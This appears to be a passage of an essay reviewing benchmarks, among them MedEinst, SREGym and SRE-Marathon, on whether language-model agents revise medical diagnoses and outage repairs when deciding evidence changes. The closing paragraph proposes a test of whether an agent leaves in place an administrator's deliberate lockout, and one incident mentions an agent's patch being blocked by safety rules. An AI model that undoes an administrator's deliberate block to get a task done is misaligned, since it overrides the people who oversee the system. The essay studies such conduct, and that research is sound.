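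Evidence that contradicts a belief may not identify the right alternative. An agent that learns its distances are simulated knows it can't rely on them, but it still doesn't know the real distances. To measure how well agents use evidence, researchers would need to include successful runs and deliberately change the evidence. They could resume saved runs with and without the contrary evidence and compare what the agent does next.

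## Matched patient cases and server outages

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models revise a diagnosis when a deciding detail in the patient's medical history changes. The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The two patients in a pair share nearly all their symptoms but have different illnesses. A model that goes by the general pattern will give both the same diagnosis, which is a medical version of the Einstellung effect.

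### One changed line

One pair describes a 22-year-old man who smokes and has a sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his oxygen is low. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the ordinary version he has had one himself, and the correct answer is that he has another. In the altered version he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct answer is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The model that Chen and colleagues use as an example answered "pneumothorax" both times.

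To build the pairs, they started with 226,814 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients. They kept only cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost the same probability. A language model turned each case into a first-person account and picked the phrase that best separated the two diseases. It then replaced that phrase with a comparable finding typical of the rival disease and left the rest of the text unchanged.

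Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked the results. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two agreed that the altered text made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely". Four doctors also reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

The models' check was too lenient because a judge could find both diagnoses plausible, but the new diagnosis has to be more likely than the old one to count as the only correct answer. In the example, an earlier clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, and a young man who smokes and has a family history of collapsed lungs is a typical candidate for one. A doctor would order a scan. The doctors' review is better evidence, but they answered yes-or-no questions about each pair. Their review would have been more convincing if they had diagnosed the altered cases without knowing the intended answer.

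### How often models kept the old diagnosis

Chen and colleagues scored each altered case only together with its ordinary counterpart, so the last three columns of this table cover the pairs in which the model got the ordinary case right.

| Model | Ordinary case correct | Both cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the correct one | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
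| GPT-5 | 54% | 16% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 11% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 12% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 7% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 11% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 12% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 41% | 12% | 54% | 29% | 18% |

The "both correct" column is a pair score, and it is low for every model. But the models dropped the old diagnosis in 34% to 57% of pairs, whereas a fixed routine would have kept it every time. The changed line evidently had some effect, though part of this may be chance, since a model may also change its answer when it reads the same ordinary case twice. The experiment didn't measure how often that happens. An experimenter could replace the deciding line with an irrelevant one, such as a broken wrist, and check how often the diagnosis still changes.

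How the researchers selected cases may partly explain why no model in the table got much more than half of the ordinary cases right. If two diagnoses are about equally likely, even a perfect diagnostician will often choose the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect, because they learn the common patterns so well that they overlook evidence against them. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both switched to the correct one in 29% of pairs. Claude more often gave a third diagnosis, which was also wrong. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

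In just over a third of GPT-5's wrong diagnoses, its reasoning never mentioned the deciding detail. In the rest, its reasoning mentioned the detail but gave it too little weight or explained it away.

Chen and colleagues also built an agent that makes a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis. When Qwen got the ordinary case in a pair right, it also got the other case right 29% of the time without these steps and 36% with them. Letting the agent learn from 853 further cases raised its accuracy on ordinary cases from 55% to 69%. In pairs where it got the ordinary case right, it then kept the old diagnosis for the other case slightly less often (34%, down from 38%), but switched to the correct one about as often as before (35%).

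MedEinst is a true swap, since each pair changes the illness and keeps nearly everything else the same. But the text supplies the deciding detail, so MedEinst tests whether a model uses evidence, not whether the model looks for it. A model could also pass with a fixed rule, such as "chest pain after an earlier clot means an embolism".

Models can also stick to a first diagnosis when evidence arrives gradually. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives examples from cases that unfold over several rounds. One model gave infection as the cause in all three rounds and never identified the patient's main illness, a relapsed bone marrow disease. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

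### A correct diagnosis and the wrong repair

MedEinst tests diagnosis but not treatment. Researchers have studied the step from diagnosis to remedy in failing online services, which usually consist of many small programs called microservices. In a web shop, one might manage the shopping cart and another the payments. Because these programs depend on each other, a fault in one can disrupt several others, and different faults can set off similar alerts.

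In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) caused eight types of fault in six services of a demonstration web shop and recorded 302 incidents. A model read the records of each incident, named the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposed a repair.

A repair consists of an operation and a target, such as restarting the payment service, plus any details the operation needs, such as a new memory limit. Qi and colleagues count a repair as valid if it meets three conditions:

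- It matches a plan on the incident's list of accepted repairs.
- It isn't on the list of rejected repairs.
- It uses an operation and a target that the incident allows.

They wrote these lists from their knowledge of the fault. For example, a fault in the domain name system (DNS) may prevent the cart service from looking up another service's address. The accepted repair is to fix the lookup, because restarting the cart service would leave the fault in place.

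The table shows how often models chose an invalid repair after correctly naming both the service and the type of fault. In one condition, software added relevant retrieved material to the model's prompt.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, with retrieved material | Invalid repair after a correct diagnosis, with retrieved material | Invalid repair after a correct diagnosis, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
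| GLM | 99.7% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 43.5% | 66.3% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 47.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen | 94.7% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| MiniMax | 92.4% | 62.0% | 75.3% |

GLM and Kimi diagnosed about 99% of incidents correctly with or without the retrieved material, but their repairs were much better with it. Without it, they may have lacked information about which repairs would work on this system, or which ones the researchers would accept.

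Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that assigns one repair to each type of fault. Given the true diagnosis, the rule chose a valid repair in 59.9% of incidents, compared with 60.5% for GLM, the best model, after a correct diagnosis. GLM's score therefore gives no reason to think it was doing anything more sophisticated than following such a rule.

The high diagnosis scores may also overstate how much the models inferred. The incident records contain the status of the software that caused the fault, including its target. If the models' input included this, they could have read the diagnosis instead of inferring it. The result would still show that naming the fault isn't enough to choose the right repair.

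"Correct diagnosis" here means two correct labels, which is less than a full explanation. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by language-model agents to diagnose simulated outages. Even when the agents named the right source, they were worse at reconstructing how the fault had spread than at listing the services it had reached. In one failed investigation, an agent got as far as the faulty service but didn't check its performance data, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom.

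### Badly formed plans and badly chosen repairs

Some repairs were invalid only because they were badly written, which has little to do with whether the model chose the right remedy. With retrieved material, the five models produced 1,510 plans, 755 of them invalid.

| Error | Plans |
|---|---|
| Wrong operation | 513 |
| Plausible operation, but an invalid plan structure | 224 |
| Right operation, wrong target | 10 |
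| No action | 8 |

Excluding the 224 badly formed plans leaves 531 invalid repairs, or 35% of all plans. Most of the invalid repairs were therefore bad choices, though some followed a wrong diagnosis.

DNS faults account for a large share of the errors. All five models failed on all 96 of these incidents, producing 480 invalid plans. On the other incidents, 73% of their plans were valid, and GLM reached 88%. The uniform failure on DNS faults may mean that the scoring requires something the models had no reason to provide. Qi and colleagues mention that the plans often left out the dependency that needed repair, but that can't explain all the failures. Even if every error other than a wrong operation had occurred on a DNS fault, at least 238 of the 480 plans would still have chosen the wrong operation.

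The models did best when the right repair was to restart a service or run more copies of it. For each of the three fault types that need one of these repairs, at least 92% of each model's plans were valid. When a service was short of memory, only 29% to 65% were valid. This suggests that the models rely on a few common repairs, although they chose correctly between restarting and adding copies.

Qi and colleagues ran all of Qwen's plans on a live copy of the shop, and each of the 146 valid plans restored it. But they counted a recovery only if the plan was also on the accepted list, so the result doesn't show whether any of the 156 invalid plans restored the shop too.

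The study compares faults that leave different traces in the records, so it isn't an obstacle swap. The models easily told most of the faults apart. The study is good evidence that a model can name a fault and still choose the wrong repair, but it doesn't show what a model would do if two faults looked the same at first.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) includes harder faults that can produce similar slowdowns. On one web shop, GPT-5's score for correct diagnosis fell from 0.87 on easy faults to 0.45 on hard ones, and on a simulated railway booking service it fell from 0.88 to zero. But the benchmark doesn't match the faults in pairs, and some hard ones also require the agent to read source code, so similar symptoms are only one possible reason for the lower scores.

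### Faults among unrelated disturbances

In Clark, Su and colleagues' *SREGym* (2026), agents diagnose and repair live systems, and a repair counts if the system recovers. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The benchmark's 90 problems include wrong settings, software bugs and failing disks. It can also combine faults. In one problem, two unrelated services fail at once, and the agent has to recognise which failure affects users.

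Clark and colleagues then added *noise*, brief disturbances that clear by themselves, such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting. In the noisy runs, the software started two kinds of disturbance every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

This works somewhat like a reverse test, so an agent that has traced the failure to its cause should reach the same diagnosis with or without noise. But noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 11 percentage points for all four combinations of agent and model. The rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 73% to 63%. Some of this loss is understandable because the agents had more to investigate in the same half-hour.

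After a correct diagnosis, the agents in *SREGym* failed to repair the system in 11% to 32% of runs, compared with 40% to 62% for the models with retrieved material in Qi and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and faults, but their scoring probably explains part of the difference. In *SREGym*, an agent could see that a repair hadn't worked and try another, and it got credit for any repair that restored the system. The agents sometimes restored the system after a wrong diagnosis too.

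Clark and colleagues also criticise how Qi and colleagues caused faults. Tools such as Chaos Mesh disrupt a healthy system from outside, so Clark and colleagues argue that the only real repair is to switch off the tool. *SREGym* instead puts an actual defect in the system, which makes it easier to tell whether a repair fits the cause.

When the agents misdiagnosed a problem, they had often settled on the first odd thing they noticed. In one problem, someone has set an invalid password on a database, and a service that depends on it keeps crashing. Agents often blamed a lack of memory because the service had a low memory limit. Yet they had also seen that the service could reach the database over the network but failed to connect to it. That points to a login problem, since a memory shortage wouldn't explain the difference. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times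 and still blamed memory.

A failing disk was even harder to identify, and all nine runs without noise missed it. The agents saw read errors and blamed the software for handling them badly, and none suggested checking the disk. They may not have considered a hardware fault, in which case more evidence about the software would not have helped.

### A rollback that came too late

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents under more pressure. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, often several at once, and the benchmark removes each after 4 to 12 minutes. It runs the agent every two minutes and doesn't signal when a fault begins.

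In one incident, a service had a bad image tag, the label that tells the system which version of a program to run. The right fix was to roll back to the previous version. Claude Code found the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help, then a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It ordered the rollback in minute 52, but the benchmark removed the fault in minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

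Tian and colleagues present this as a case where the agent knew the cause and still failed to fix it. But finding the affected service is only part of a diagnosis. If Claude Code thought the service had a wrong setting, the configuration changes were reasonable attempts to fix it, and the mistake was in the diagnosis. Claude Code was also running on a model from Moonshot or OpenAI, not Anthropic, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude models.

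In another run, an agent called Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in a different web shop. It rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. The comparison shows that an agent could make the repair in time, but it isn't a swap, because the cause was the same while the agent, the shop and the other active faults all differed.

Runbook, one of the ten methods that Tian and colleagues tested, has a fixed repertoire of responses. It uses no language model and looks up each alert in a table. If a program is stuck waiting to start, for instance, the table prescribes a restart, whatever the cause. Runbook scored 33.5 out of 100, and only Keep-agent, running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, scored higher, with 41.3. But most of the points came from grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, so the scores are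 weak evidence of which method chose the best repairs.

Time pressure seems to explain part of this. A simple agent repaired half of the faults when there were only five and all stayed active until the end of the run, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, but a low repair rate in the full test may partly reflect slow work rather than a poor understanding of the faults.

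### How to make two outages look alike

None of these outage benchmarks gives an agent the same alert for two matched causes, but *SREGym* has most of the parts for such a test. An experimenter could start with the database problem and make the service crash either from a wrong password, with enough memory, or from a memory limit that is too low, with the right password. Both versions would begin with the same alert, that the service keeps restarting, and the agent could check the logs, the memory use and the database connection.

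The agent should correct the password in the first version and raise the memory limit in the second. The experimenter would record the agent's diagnosis, the first repair it tries and whether the service recovers. Any plan that clearly describes an action would count, even if a field is missing. The experimenter could then distinguish an agent that misdiagnosed the crash from one that understood it but chose the wrong repair.

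A third version could test whether the agent respects a deliberate block. The service would crash because an administrator had changed the database password to lock the service out during an investigation, and a note in the change log would explain this. Restoring the old password would stop the crashes, but the agent should leave the new password in place and report the problem.
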